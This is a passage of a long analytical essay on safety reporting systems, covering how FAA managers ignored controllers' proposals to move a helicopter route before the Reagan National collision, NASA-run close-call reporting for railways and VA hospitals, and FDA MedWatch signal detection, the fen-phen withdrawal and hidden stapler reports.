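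Controllers formed a working group on helicopters in 2013. After that year's near miss, the group proposed moving Route 4 east, over Interstate 295. One member told the NTSB that the proposal went to the tower's manager, but knew of no action or formal reply. Another recalled hearing that the route had to stay where it was for security or continuity of government. Members said they later raised the idea again. The NTSB could not obtain any document recording these requests or a reply, so this account depends on the members' memories.

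The evidence is firmer for a later request, made in 2022, when the group proposed marking three collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33. The same package included changes to helicopter zones to reduce noise. The FAA's charting office made those changes but rejected the hotspots. Its manager testified that hotspots apply to movement on the ground and are not in the specification for this type of chart. The markings might not have prevented the collision, since they would only have told pilots and controllers to take extra care, but the group had correctly identified where one could happen.

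Local staff also wanted fewer landings per hour. Controllers often sent arriving airplanes to runway 33 to make room for departures on runway 1. In May 2023 the regional radar facility asked to cut the arrival rate for runway 1 in good weather from 36 airplanes an hour to 32. The tower's operations manager told investigators that district management had called the request "too political" and told local staff to "stand down". Three weeks after the collision, the FAA reduced the rate to 30.

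### Which failure mattered most

The Army had too few reports, and its pilots' accounts might have strengthened the case for moving the route. The FAA's national analysts, the airline and the unions had reports but did not recognise the pattern. Neither problem explains what happened to the tower's proposals. Controllers had recognised the hazard by 2013 and marked its location in 2022, but they could not change the route, and nobody who could appears to have been required to answer them.

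In its statement of probable cause, quoted in the aviation site AeroXplorer's *100% 防げた* ("100% preventable"), the NTSB blames the FAA for placing the route so close to a landing path, failing to review routes and data regularly, and failing to act on recommendations to reduce the risk.

Congress also commissioned a study of the wider safety system, the National Academies' *Aviation Safety in the National Capital Region*, published in November 2026. The accompanying release, *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*, focuses more on analysis, reporting the committee's finding that the FAA had not consistently used its safety information to identify new hazards or check whether its fixes worked. The agency often corrected breaches of procedure without asking what had allowed them. The committee also found that the Army's risk assessment for the flight did not explicitly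 list collision with a civilian aircraft as a hazard. A second study will examine records of close calls involving military aircraft, so the history of these near misses is still incomplete.

### Remedies and replies

The NTSB made 50 recommendations in its final report, 33 of them to the FAA. It wants the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters and promptly notify everyone involved in one. It also asks the FAA to make sure that annual reviews of helicopter charts take place and that helicopter routes are vertically separated from landing paths. These measures would make patterns easier to recognise, and a yearly review would give an official a regular occasion to act on them. None of these measures would require the FAA to explain why it turned down a controller's proposal.

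A duty to reply would not guarantee action either. Since 2008 the NTSB had argued for ADS-B In, cockpit equipment that shows pilots the positions other aircraft broadcast. In November 2024, less than three months before the collision, the FAA replied to a narrower recommendation about air tours by saying its existing rules were adequate. An NTSB simulation indicated that ADS-B In with spoken alerts would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact, compared with about 20 seconds from the system on board.

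Congress has taken up legislation on that equipment. According to ACSF (2026), a safety foundation for charter aviation, the House's Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency (ALERT) Act overlaps with the Senate's ROTOR Act. On November 17, 2026, senators announced a deal to require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate after deadly American Airlines-Black Hawk crash* (Funk, 2026) reports that lawmakers had not yet settled the military provisions, though Senator Ted Cruz expected the bill to pass by the end of the year. The equipment would help a pilot avoid a helicopter, but requiring it would not oblige officials to respond when a controller asks for a helicopter route to be moved. Because negotiators have been trying to address all 50 NTSB recommendations, the final law may also cover the database and the notifications.

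The FAA removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts on March 14, 2025, six weeks after the collision and about twelve years after controllers first proposed moving it. Any security reason for keeping the route was evidently not decisive. In January 2026 the agency told the NTSB that it had audited helicopter charts nationwide, planned to finish updating them by late October, and in December would publish clearer rules for designing routes. A senior FAA official also testified that the agency now supported requiring ADS-B In. The tower's operations manager called its safety culture before the collision "robust" and complained that outsiders had since imposed changes without consulting its staff.

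The Army's own investigation, released in October 2026, found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). An Army official had earlier told the NTSB that Defense Department policy required the Army to monitor flight data, which could have revealed helicopters flying too high, but that the department had declined to fund the monitoring.

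In 2025, however, the Army began sending every report in its near-miss system to the reporter's unit safety officer, who must respond in some way, for example by raising the problem at a safety meeting. A pilot who reports a close call on a helicopter route should now hear back from the unit, but the requirement does not apply to the FAA, which is the only body that can change the route.

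## NASA's reporting system copied for railways and hospitals

NASA has run two copies of its aviation reporting system in other industries. The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), funded by the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), collects reports of near misses and unsafe conditions from American railroad workers. The Patient Safety Reporting System collected similar reports from staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the largest hospital network in the United States. The railway system has grown from four pilot sites into a national programme, but the VA appears to have dropped the hospital system. Both copied the aviation system's confidentiality, but only the railway system sent each report to a team whose job was to propose a fix.

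### Why the railroads had to sign

The FAA can take away a pilot's licence over a mistake, but a railroad worker has at least as much to fear from the railroad. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) reports that managers in the industry routinely disciplined people for breaking safety rules. A 1908 law made it even riskier to speak openly, because it requires injured railroad workers to prove that their employer was negligent and bases their compensation on how much of the blame falls on each side. The FRA's accident database showed what had happened but not why, and accidents caused by human error had hardly declined in a decade.

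In 2003 the FRA invited railroads and unions to a workshop on how other industries handled close calls. Negotiating a model agreement then took two years, and it took until 2011 to find four railroads willing to try it. Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific, both freight railroads, each joined for one area. The other two were passenger railroads, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak.

A railroad joins by signing an agreement with its unions and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA). The parties to the FRA's *Pilot Confidential Close Call Reporting System Implementing Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), for example, are the FRA, the freight railroad Norfolk Southern and two unions. NASA receives the reports but does not sign. The agreement defines which events qualify, how soon a worker must report, how many members of a crew must report and how the parties will settle disputes. NASA explains that,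 for qualifying events, the railroad waives discipline and the FRA waives enforcement. The FRA also has to suspend some of its rules, which require a railroad to withdraw an engineer's certification after certain violations or risk a fine.

This protection can extend to events that managers already know about. If a train runs through a switch set the wrong way and damages it, someone will find the damage, so secrecy can't protect the crew. Many agreements still let the crew avoid discipline if they promptly tell management and also file a confidential report.

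The promise does not cover every event, and this has caused trouble. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, heard of workers who reported an event they thought was covered and then faced discipline because it was not. Afterwards people sent fewer reports, or left out details that might identify them. Once railroads installed positive train control, an automatic safety system, managers could also see speeding they would previously have missed, so the agreements on what was covered needed revision.

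### The team that must propose a fix

NASA's analysts wait to see whether anyone else reports the same event, then remove identifying information from the report, much as they do with aviation reports. They send it to a peer review team at the railroad where the event happened. The team usually includes workers, managers and an FRA inspector, who are not allowed to discuss the details elsewhere.

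The team looks for causes by repeatedly asking why. For the damaged switch, it might ask whether the crew were tired, whether someone misunderstood an instruction, and whether pressure to keep trains moving contributed. It then recommends corrective actions. Members can sometimes carry these out themselves, but expensive or company-wide changes go to a support team of middle and senior managers. In the design Ranney and colleagues describe, the managers tell the review team what they think of every proposal and what they plan to do about it. Nobody was obliged to give such an answer to the controllers who proposed moving the helicopter route at Reagan National.

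Multer and colleagues found that managers might still delay or reject a costly proposal from the review team, or ask for risk analyses and budgets that the team could not produce. Most team members had other jobs on the railroad and spent only a small part of their time on the team's work.

Multer and colleagues also classified 232 corrective actions that railroads had taken:

| Type of corrective action | Share |
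|---|---|
| Rules, procedures, training or supervision | 43.5% |
| Signs, job aids and other information | 27.2% |
| Safer equipment or physical design | 15.5% |
| Workers' behaviour, such as using protective gear | 13.8% |

Railroads thus changed equipment in fewer than one case in six. A new sign costs less than a new switch, but it works only if a tired worker notices it. Some of the cheaper measures look useful, though. CBS News describes a railroad that had employees act out scenarios from the reports while instructors and experienced colleagues commented, training that other railroads have since adopted.

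Protecting reporters' identities slows the process. When Multer and colleagues studied it, NASA held each report for at least 30 days so that its arrival would not reveal who sent it, and processing could take 90 days. Only 50% to 60% of reporters responded when NASA asked for more detail. NASA has since shortened some of the waiting periods, and it can alert a railroad to an urgent hazard within about five days. At very small railroads, even a month's delay may not hide the reporter, because a manager can often work out who it is from the time of day and the job involved.

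### What happened at the pilot sites

Ranney and colleagues followed each of the four pilot sites for five years. They compared accident and disciplinary records over time, surveyed workers about safety culture, and interviewed people on all sides. Derailments fell at three sites. One had 41% fewer derailments caused by human error, another had 30% fewer derailments when workers used the system heavily, and the third had a 20% reduction. Injuries fell by 18% at one site, also during heavy use. Disciplinary hearings became less common at two sites, and safety culture improved at all four.

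These results are much better evidence than a count of reports, but they do not establish that the system caused the improvement. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that railroads were not randomly assigned to join or stay out. The four had volunteered after years of recruitment, so their managers may have been unusually interested in safety. Managers may also have been paying more attention in other ways during periods of heavy reporting. The evaluators chose the most suitable measures separately for each site, which made it easier to find something that had improved. Not every fall in derailments was statistically significant. One of the evaluators worked for the FRA, which paid for the programme and the study.

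A later comparison included railroads outside the programme. According to CBS News, an FRA analysis published in 2024 found that accidents and incidents per million train miles had fallen by about 20% at participating railroads since they joined, and by 3% at other railroads over the same period. But no dedicated freight railroad belonged to the programme in 2019, so the analysis largely compared passenger railroads with freight railroads. Multer and colleagues could not settle the question with the railroads' own data, because most railroads kept only informal records of their reports and fixes.

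By 2019 both freight railroads in the pilot had left. Derailments had fallen at three of the pilot's four sites, so at least one of the two railroads left after its derailments fell. With Norfolk Southern's 2024 pilot, the program again included a large freight railroad. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) examined one such pilot, but it was meant to improve how the railroad ran the pilot, so it cannot show whether accidents fell.

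The pilot programs also tested whether the recipient had to be NASA. The first three sites sent their reports to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, a federal agency with its own confidentiality law, and only the Amtrak site sent its reports to NASA. So at least two of the three sites where derailments fell had used the statistics bureau. Workers evidently needed a recipient they could trust, but it did not need NASA's record in aviation.

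Such a system costs more per report in a smaller industry. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing about its reporting programmes, NASA expected about 4,000 railway reports and 126,000 aviation reports a year. It estimated that the processing contract for each programme would cost roughly $3 million a year, or about $750 per railway report and $24 per aviation report. Aviation reports cost less partly because airlines forward most of them electronically.

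### The second channel at the VA's hospitals

The VA signed its agreement with NASA in May 2000, six months after the Institute of Medicine estimated that accidents killed up to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. NASA launched the system nationally in April 2002. Any staff member could fill in a form much like the aviation one. *The Patient Safety Reporting System Overview* (Connell, 2002) includes a sample report from someone who had taken a morphine injection to a patient's bedside and found that it was twice the ordered dose. The pharmacy had run out of the smaller size and sent a note asking staff to discard half, but the reporter had not seen the note.

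A federal statute, 38 USC 5705, kept the reports confidential. The VA also promised not to use a report, or anything derived from it, for discipline or other adverse action. The protection did not cover crimes, deliberately unsafe acts or suspected abuse of patients. Like the aviation regulation, the promise as worded covered only the report, not the mistake itself, which was less protection than many railroad workers received.

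The VA already had an internal system, which required staff to report both harm and close calls. GAO's *VA Patient Safety Program* (2004), a study by Congress's auditors, describes how it worked. A patient safety manager at each hospital decided which reports needed investigation. A team of staff, usually five to seven people, then had 45 days to find the causes and plan a remedy. The team was supposed to tell whoever reported the problem what it recommended.

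NASA's channel was an optional addition. NASA removed the names of people and hospitals from reports, sent selected reports to the VA's National Center for Patient Safety, and published a newsletter. These steps could warn other hospitals about a confusing drug label. But if the problem was a storage cupboard on one ward, the staff there might never learn that the report was about their ward, so no local team could investigate.

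GAO interviewed 81 randomly chosen doctors and nurses at four VA facilities. Only 51% knew they could report to NASA, even after interviewers had explained the option to those who did not recognise it, while 78% knew about the internal investigations. At one facility, many staff feared punishment and distrusted management, which made them the people most likely to need an outside recipient.

GAO also found a facility where staff rarely reported close calls to the internal system for six months, then filed 240 reports in the next six, after leaders told them patient safety was a priority and began offering simple rewards. A nurse at a VA facility received a cafeteria gift certificate after finding potassium chloride, which can kill, in a drawer with liquid Tylenol. Confidential reporting to an outside body is not the only way to get people to report, though leaders are less likely to try this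 approach in a hospital where staff are frightened.

The number of reports that NASA received from the VA is unclear. *Confidential Reporting Systems*, a VA National Center for Patient Safety web page archived in January 2009, counts 427,900 safety reports in the VA's internal system but gives no figure for NASA's. It calls the NASA channel a "safety valve" for events that staff would not report elsewhere. A handful of serious reports could make such a channel worth keeping, but judging its value would require a record of what those reports changed.

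The end of the arrangement is just as poorly documented. According to the 2009 page, the VA still had a contract with NASA. A later page, the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *About the National Center for Patient Safety*, was written about 13 years after the internal system began and describes only that system and its more than one million reports. This suggests the VA stopped using NASA's system between 2009 and about 2012, although a missing description is weak evidence. Cost, low use and duplication are plausible reasons, but neither agency's account confirms any of them. The VA now shares an internal reporting system with the military, according to the Defense Health Agency (2024). The NASA programme's current website, *Patient Safety Reporting System*, does not mention the VA and offers the service to any medical organisation that arranges it in advance.

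### Which features travelled

| | Railway system | VA hospital system |
|---|---|---|
| What the reporter gained | Secrecy, plus no company discipline or FRA penalty for qualifying events | Secrecy, plus a promise not to use the report for discipline |
| Whose consent it needed | Each railroad's and its unions' | The VA's, for all its hospitals |
| Who had to propose a fix | A review team at the railroad concerned | No local team; selected reports went to the VA's national centre |
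| Outcome | Still running, though some railroads have left | Apparently ended |

Confidentiality was the easiest feature of NASA's system to copy, while its independence from the employer was harder. A pilot can report to NASA and qualify for the FAA's waiver without the airline's approval, but only a railroad can promise not to discipline its own workers. The railway system therefore offers more protection to fewer people. A company can also end that protection by leaving the system, and AI developers' safe harbors have the same weakness.

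Two cases cannot prove that review teams are why the railway system survived and the hospital system, which had none, ended. The railroads also had union support, a regulator willing to waive its own rules, and no equivalent of the VA's large internal system. The VA did have teams that investigated reports and planned fixes, but they belonged to that internal system, which it kept. In both industries, reports kept coming in where a team had a duty to work on them. That fits the idea that such a team matters at least as much as an outside recipient, but the VA might have dropped NASA's system for an unrelated reason, such as its budget.

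The FRA is now testing review teams at small railroads made up of people from outside the company. This should make it harder for a manager to identify and punish someone who files a report. But the outsiders will know less about the track and equipment, and they will still need the railroad's managers to carry out their proposals.

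## The FDA's MedWatch

A railroad's review team can propose a fix, but managers decide whether to make it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more power because it decides which drugs and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Its MedWatch programme, launched in 1993, takes reports of suspected harm from doctors, pharmacists and patients. Separate rules require manufacturers to pass on the reports they receive. But the FDA allowed these products onto the market, so a report of serious harm may be evidence that the agency made a mistake.

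### Two routes into one database

A doctor, pharmacist or nurse who suspects that a drug has harmed a patient can fill in form 3500, which dates from 1993. Patients and their families got their own form, 3500B, in 2013. Toki and Ono (2018), in *Spontaneous Reporting on Adverse Events by Consumers in the United States*, explain that form 3500B covers the same information, apart from the reporter's occupation, in language that a first-time user can follow. People can use either form to report any *adverse event*, meaning something bad that happened after treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it.

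Federal law does not require doctors to report, because the states regulate medical practice, but it does require manufacturers to. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Current Adverse Event Reporting Systems* (2007), a drug company must report a serious and previously unknown event within 15 days and investigate it further. It must also send the FDA reports quarterly for a drug's first three years on the market and annually after that. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the company fails to report. Hospitals have a narrower duty to report deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices.

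For drugs, both routes lead to the same database. It receives more than 2 million reports a year and holds over 20 million, according to Citizen Portal's *How FDA’s Division of Pharmacovigilance tracks drug safety* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a talk FDA staff gave that June. About 5% of reports, or roughly 100,000 a year, come directly from patients and health workers through MedWatch.

Patients do report problems with drugs. *Population-scale identification of differential adverse events before and during a pandemic* classified the original reporters in 3.7 million drug reports and found that 55.1% were consumers and 16.0% were physicians. Most of these people must have told the manufacturer, which then told the FDA, and a patient who calls the number on the box may never have heard of MedWatch.

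Reports seem to lose information when they pass through manufacturers. Toki and Ono cite an analysis of serious reports from 2014 that checked for the patient's age and sex, the date of the event and usable medical terms. All four were present in 86.2% of the reports sent directly to the FDA, but in only 40.4% of those that manufacturers sent on the 15-day schedule. *Why are there deadly drugs?* also refers to documented incidents in which drug companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported to regulators. Direct reports are therefore more valuable than their 5% share suggests, since they give the FDA an account that the company has not handled.

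### What the new system replaced

On March 11, 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). It replaces the databases that store and display reports, while MedWatch remains a way to submit them. The FDA had been processing about 6 million reports a year, on products from vaccines to pet food, in seven databases that cost about $37 million a year to run. The agency expects AEMS to save about $120 million over five years.

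| Older system | Products | Move to AEMS |
|---|---|---|
| FAERS | Drugs, biological medicines, cosmetics | March 2026 |
| VAERS | Vaccines | March 2026, for display only |
| AERS (two databases) | Animal drugs and animal food | March 2026 |
| MAUDE | Medical devices | Planned for May 2026 |
| HFCS | Human food and dietary supplements | Planned for May 2026 |
| CTPAE | Tobacco products and e-cigarettes | Planned for May 2026 |

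Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's note to drug and device makers, says the launch did not change the FDA's reporting requirements for companies. The vaccine system, which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), kept its own website and reporting forms.

The FDA presented real-time publication as a major improvement on quarterly releases. BioSpace's *FDA To Publish Drug-Related Adverse Event Reports Daily* describes daily updates to the old database, so the change had come earlier for drugs. Faster publication lets outside researchers look for problems without waiting months for the data. It also lets frightening but mistaken reports reach the public before anyone has assessed them, and the FDA warns users that the reports may not have been medically confirmed.

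The FDA says AEMS will also manage consumer complaints, allegations of regulatory misconduct and whistleblowers' submissions. This change is riskier because a single platform can keep accusations apart from ordinary safety reports only if staff sort them correctly when they arrive.

### How analysts find a signal

Analysts can't read 2 million reports a year with equal care, so they use statistics to look for a *signal*, a hint that a drug may cause an event nobody had linked to it, or may cause a known one more often than expected.

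One of the simplest measures is the *proportional reporting ratio*, which Britain's medicines regulator has used. Izem, Sanchez-Kam and colleagues (2018), in *Sources of Safety Data and Statistical Strategies for Design and Analysis*, define it by comparing two proportions: the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular event, and the same share among reports on all other drugs. Suppose the database holds 400 reports on a new drug, 20 of which mention liver failure. It also holds 200,000 reports on other drugs, 1,000 of which mention liver failure. The ratio is

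(20 / 400) ÷ (1,000 / 200,000) = 0.05 ÷ 0.005 = 10.

Liver failure thus makes up ten times as large a share of the new drug's reports as of other drugs' reports. That does not mean the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely, because the calculation would give the same result whether the 400 reports came from 10,000 patients taking the drug or 10 million.

The number of reports matters as well as the ratio. With only 2 mentions of liver failure in 40 reports, the ratio would still be 10, but a single mistaken diagnosis could halve it. Analysts can allow for this by calculating a confidence interval and flagging the drug only if the lower end exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. In the first example, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is

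√(1/20 − 1/400 + 1/1,000 − 1/200,000) ≈ 0.22,

which gives a 95% interval of about 6.5 to 15. With 2 mentions in 40 reports, the interval runs from about 2.6 to 39.

Now suppose a television programme covers the drug and prompts 40 more people to report liver failure. They all had it before the broadcast, and the drug is no more dangerous than it was. The ratio becomes

(60 / 440) ÷ 0.005 ≈ 27.

Publicity can also hide a problem. If the programme had instead prompted 400 complaints about headaches, the drug would have 800 reports but still 20 cases of liver failure, and the ratio would fall to 5.

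| Reports on the drug | Mentioning liver failure | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 10 | 6.5–15 |
| 40 | 2 | 10 | 2.6–39 |
| 440, after publicity about liver failure | 60 | 27 | 21–35 |
| 800, after publicity about headaches | 20 | 5 | 3.2–7.7 |

The interval does not protect against this, because it accounts for chance but not for a change in who decides to report. After the first broadcast, it lies entirely above the original interval and is narrower relative to the ratio, so the inflated ratio looks more certain than the original did. Lawsuits can have an effect similar to the broadcast's, and lawyers were the original reporters of 3.1% of the 3.7 million reports.

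The FDA uses a more elaborate method, the multi-item gamma Poisson shrinker. It divides the number of reports for each pair of drug and event by the number expected, then pulls the ratio towards 1, meaning no association, when the numbers are small. With thousands of drugs and thousands of possible events, some pairs will have high ratios by chance, and this adjustment removes many of these false alarms. Like the simpler method, it cannot correct for extra reports prompted by a television programme.

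Staff then examine individual cases, asking whether the event began soon after the first dose, whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, whether it returned when the patient resumed, and whether larger doses made it worse. They also look for other explanations, such as the illness the drug was meant to treat. A report needs only a patient, a product, an event and a reporter to be valid, but one that contains nothing more is of little use at this stage.

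The FDA may act without statistics when an event is rare and striking. *The Public's Stake in Adverse Event Reporting*, published by the agency, describes a patient who became paralysed after surgery on a cracked rib. The surgeon had used a product to stop bleeding near the spine, and the product had swollen and pressed on the spinal cord. That one report led to an important change in the labelling. The FDA also revised the label for the antibiotic linezolid after four reports of a serious bone marrow condition within four months of approval.

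A drug's harm is much harder to detect when it takes the form of a common illness. If a drug slightly raises the risk of heart attacks among older patients, their doctors will see heart attacks they would have expected anyway and have no reason to report them. The Institute of Medicine records the pharmacologist Alastair Wood's criticism that MedWatch and similar systems look for rare events and miss frequent, serious ones.

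### Consumers' reports and professionals' reports

Toki and Ono compared 25,814 reports that consumers and health workers had sent directly to the FDA in the first half of 2016. The public data did not show which form a reporter had used, so they put people who called themselves consumers on the professional form in one group and people with no stated occupation in another. They assumed that most of the second group had used the consumer form, because reports with no stated occupation rose sharply after the FDA introduced it.

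That second group sent 37% of the reports, while pharmacists sent 44%. In 2005, health professionals had sent 72% of voluntary reports. The consumer form evidently brought in many new reporters, although the FDA also improved its website in 2013, which may have brought in some of them.

Both groups of consumers reported disability much more often than professionals did, and more of their reports concerned women. They also listed more of the patient's other medicines, which helps an analyst who suspects a drug interaction, but they left out the date of the event more often. The median delay was 22 days for self-described consumers, 15 for both physicians and people with no stated occupation, and 9.5 for pharmacists.

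The groups often reported on different drugs. People with no stated occupation most often named the diabetes drug metformin and the contraceptive hormone levonorgestrel, whereas physicians most often named the cancer drug cisplatin. Hospital doctors see what happens during chemotherapy, while patients know what it is like to take a pill at home for years. Toki and Ono conclude that consumers can add information that professionals may not emphasise, but that analysts should be careful about pooling the two groups' reports. A new reporting form can change the mix of reports, and therefore the reporting ratio, even if the drugs stay the same.

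Consumers' reports also miss some groups of people. FDA's *Sociodemographic Characteristics of Adverse Event Reporting* counted the reports consumers sent through MedWatch from each US county between 2011 and 2015. The lowest quarter of counties sent fewer than 5.5 reports per 100,000 residents over the five years, and the highest quarter sent more than 17.6. Reporting was lower in counties with more rural residents, more American Indian or Alaska Native residents and more people with limited English. The number of prescriptions per resident did not explain the gap after adjusting for other factors. The study compared counties rather than individuals, so it could not show which residents had not reported, but a side effect concentrated in one of these communities could easily go unnoticed.

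### How many events nobody reports

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), a systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries, provides the best-known estimate of under-reporting. Researchers in each study used intensive methods to find drug reactions, then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

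Because of that spread, an official deciding whether to restrict a drug cannot simply multiply the number of reports by a standard factor. If 94% of cases go unreported, 20 reports represent about 330 cases. At 82% they represent about 110, and at 98% they represent 1,000.

Serious reactions often go unreported too. In general practice, the median under-reporting rate fell from 95% for all reactions to 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospital studies it was still 95% for serious reactions. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canadian doctors reported only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away, but 71.6% of severe skin reactions at one Australian centre led to a report.

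None of these figures measures MedWatch specifically. Daniel Troy, a former FDA chief counsel, told the Institute of Medicine that the agency generally assumes people report one event in ten. This working assumption falls within the range of the studies but may be badly wrong for any particular drug.

Doctors' reasons for not reporting are mostly mundane. A doctor has to suspect that the drug was responsible, remember that MedWatch exists, find the form and spend unpaid time filling it in. Some also fear being sued. MedWatch has no equivalent of the waiver of penalties that draws pilots to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the FDA could offer doctors little protection anyway, because it does not license them and cannot stop patients from suing.

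### From a clinic in Fargo to a national withdrawal

In December 1994 Pam Ruff, who performed heart scans at a medical centre in Fargo, North Dakota, noticed two fairly young women with leaking heart valves, a rare problem before the age of 50. Both were taking "fen-phen", a combination of the appetite suppressants fenfluramine and phentermine. The FDA had approved each drug for short-term use, but never the combination. Doctors prescribed it anyway, as the law allowed, and by 1996 they were writing more than 18 million prescriptions a year.

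*Diet Drug Debacle* (Fackelmann, 1997) reports that Ruff asked the centre's cardiologists whether the drugs could be responsible, and that they put the two cases down to chance. They noted, as she did, that nobody had previously reported valve trouble with these drugs. Ruff kept a file anyway, and over the next two years it grew to 20 women. Then one of the cardiologists, Jack Crary, treated a fen-phen patient with signs of heart failure who had developed a murmur during her diet. He went back to Ruff's cases and found "the same story over and over".

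Crary called the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, where doctors also suspected fen-phen. A surgeon there had operated on a 41-year-old woman whose heart valves were glistening white, like valves damaged by the migraine drug ergotamine. She had never taken ergotamine, but she had taken fen-phen. The surgeon asked the clinic's pharmacy whether anyone had reported that the diet drugs caused valve problems. The pharmacy said no, according to a *New York Times* article reproduced by Chance, a statistics teaching project.

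In both places, the lack of earlier reports counted against the suspicion. But most doctors did not know about the damage, so they could not have reported it. In later surveys, only 17% of patients with affected valves had a murmur that a doctor could hear. To report the damage, someone first had to scan the heart and connect the result to a diet pill.

The two centres assembled 24 cases and announced them on July 8, 1997, seven weeks before the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the paper. The FDA issued a warning the same day and put the total at 33 cases, including nine it had received separately. It then wrote to 700,000 health workers and institutions asking for more reports. The CDC's *Cardiac Valvulopathy Associated with Exposure to Fenfluramine or Dexfenfluramine* (1997) counts 144 reports by September 30, including some about dexfenfluramine, a close chemical relative that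 the FDA had approved the year before. Of the 132 reports with complete information, 113 met the agency's definition of a case. Twenty-seven of those patients had needed valve-replacement surgery, after which three of them died.

Publicity had more than quadrupled the number of reports nationwide in twelve weeks, although the drugs were as dangerous as before. A reporting ratio from September 1997 would therefore have been almost meaningless as a measure of risk. But the FDA had asked for the reports to find cases, and the surge helped it do that.

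To estimate the risk, the agency needed evidence that included the number of people examined, which voluntary reports cannot show. In early September it received results from five groups of doctors who had scanned patients on the drugs, most of whom had no symptoms. Of 284 patients, 32.8% had damaged valves by the FDA's definition. Preliminary studies of the general population suggested a figure of 5% or less.

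The surveys had weaknesses too. Some used whichever patients were available, nobody had scanned the patients before treatment, and researchers had not yet established how common leaking valves were among obese people who had never taken the drugs. Still, all five groups found a rate between 30% and 38%, several times the expected rate. At the FDA's request, the manufacturers withdrew fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine on September 15, 69 days after the first announcement. Phentermine, which no evidence linked to valve damage on its own, stayed on sale.

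The CDC estimated that between 1.2 million and 4.7 million Americans had taken fenfluramine or dexfenfluramine. If the drugs had damaged the heart valves of even a tenth of the people in the lower estimate, that would be 120,000 people, compared with 144 reports. MedWatch helped in the ten weeks after the announcement by giving doctors somewhere to send their cases. It played little part in the previous 31 months, when the warning depended on Ruff's own file and a phone call between cardiologists.

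### The device reports that doctors could not see

Manufacturers of medical devices must also report injuries and malfunctions, and for decades most of these reports went into MAUDE, a public database. But from the late 1990s the FDA let some manufacturers send summaries of well-known problems to an internal database. This spared the companies and the agency from processing thousands of near-identical reports one at a time. Few outsiders knew of the arrangement, and a former FDA commissioner said he had never heard of it.

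In March 2019 Kaiser Health News reported that companies had filed at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016 in an internal FDA database instead of the public one. Some involved surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations and can cause fatal bleeding or infection if they misfire. For 2016 the public database held 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the internal one held nearly 10,000 malfunctions. A reporting ratio calculated from the public data would therefore have used less than 1% of that year's stapler reports.

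The surgeon Douglas Kwazneski ran into this gap after a stapler locked during an appendectomy. He searched the public database for similar cases and found none. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. His search had failed because the FDA had agreed to keep the reports outside the public database. The cardiologists in Fargo had taken comfort from an absence of reports, but in their case nobody had filed any.

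The same month, the FDA told surgeons that it had received more than 41,000 reports about staplers and staples between 2011 and March 2018, including 366 deaths. It ended the summary programme in 2019 and released about 5.7 million reports from the previous two decades. In 2021 it moved staplers for internal use into a stricter regulatory class, so manufacturers must now submit evidence before selling a new one.

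There was a reasonable case for summaries, since an analyst learns little from the nine-thousandth description of the same fault and a regulator with limited staff should spend its time on new problems. But a surgeon choosing between devices can learn something from a count of 10,000 reports, and the FDA could have published the summaries without processing each report. Better reporting would not have helped, because the FDA already had the information. Outsiders did not, so they could not press the agency to act.

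### When the recipient is the regulator

The FDA has the authority to respond in many ways. FDA's *Drug Safety Priorities Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) lists public warnings, changes to a drug's prescribing information, compulsory studies, special safety programmes for prescribers and patients, and, rarely, a request that the company withdraw the drug. NASA, by contrast, can only send alerts. The fenfluramine withdrawal was formally voluntary, but the FDA had requested it and could have imposed serious consequences for refusal.

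Critics object that the FDA is judging its own approval decisions when it reviews safety reports. Soon after the fenfluramine withdrawal, the epidemiologist Brian Strom told *Science News* that the FDA had "a vested interest" in justifying its original decision to approve a drug. He belonged to a committee of doctors, pharmacists and other drug experts that wanted an independent scientific body to monitor drugs already on sale. The FDA has a separate surveillance office, but it is part of the same centre that approves new drugs. Drug companies' fees help pay for that centre, and some of its safety work fulfils commitments attached to those fees.

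Fenfluramine is an awkward example for Strom's argument. The FDA asked for the withdrawal of dexfenfluramine the year after approving it, based on preliminary surveys with obvious flaws. An agency determined to defend its decision could have cited those flaws as a reason to wait. But a respected clinic and a leading medical journal had already made the danger public, so waiting would also have been embarrassing. The FDA was slow in handling the stapler reports, when outsiders could see much less, although overwork could explain this just as well as self-protection.

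Overwork is a plausible explanation. Drug reports rose from under 300,000 in 2004 to just over 1.2 million in 2014, mostly because companies sent more of them. Citeline's *Adverse Event Reports Rising, FDA Staffing Levels Not Keeping Pace* describes staffing as falling behind. An independent body would face the same number of reports. It would have no approvals of its own to defend, but it would have to persuade the FDA to act, much as air traffic controllers had to persuade the FAA to move a helicopter route.

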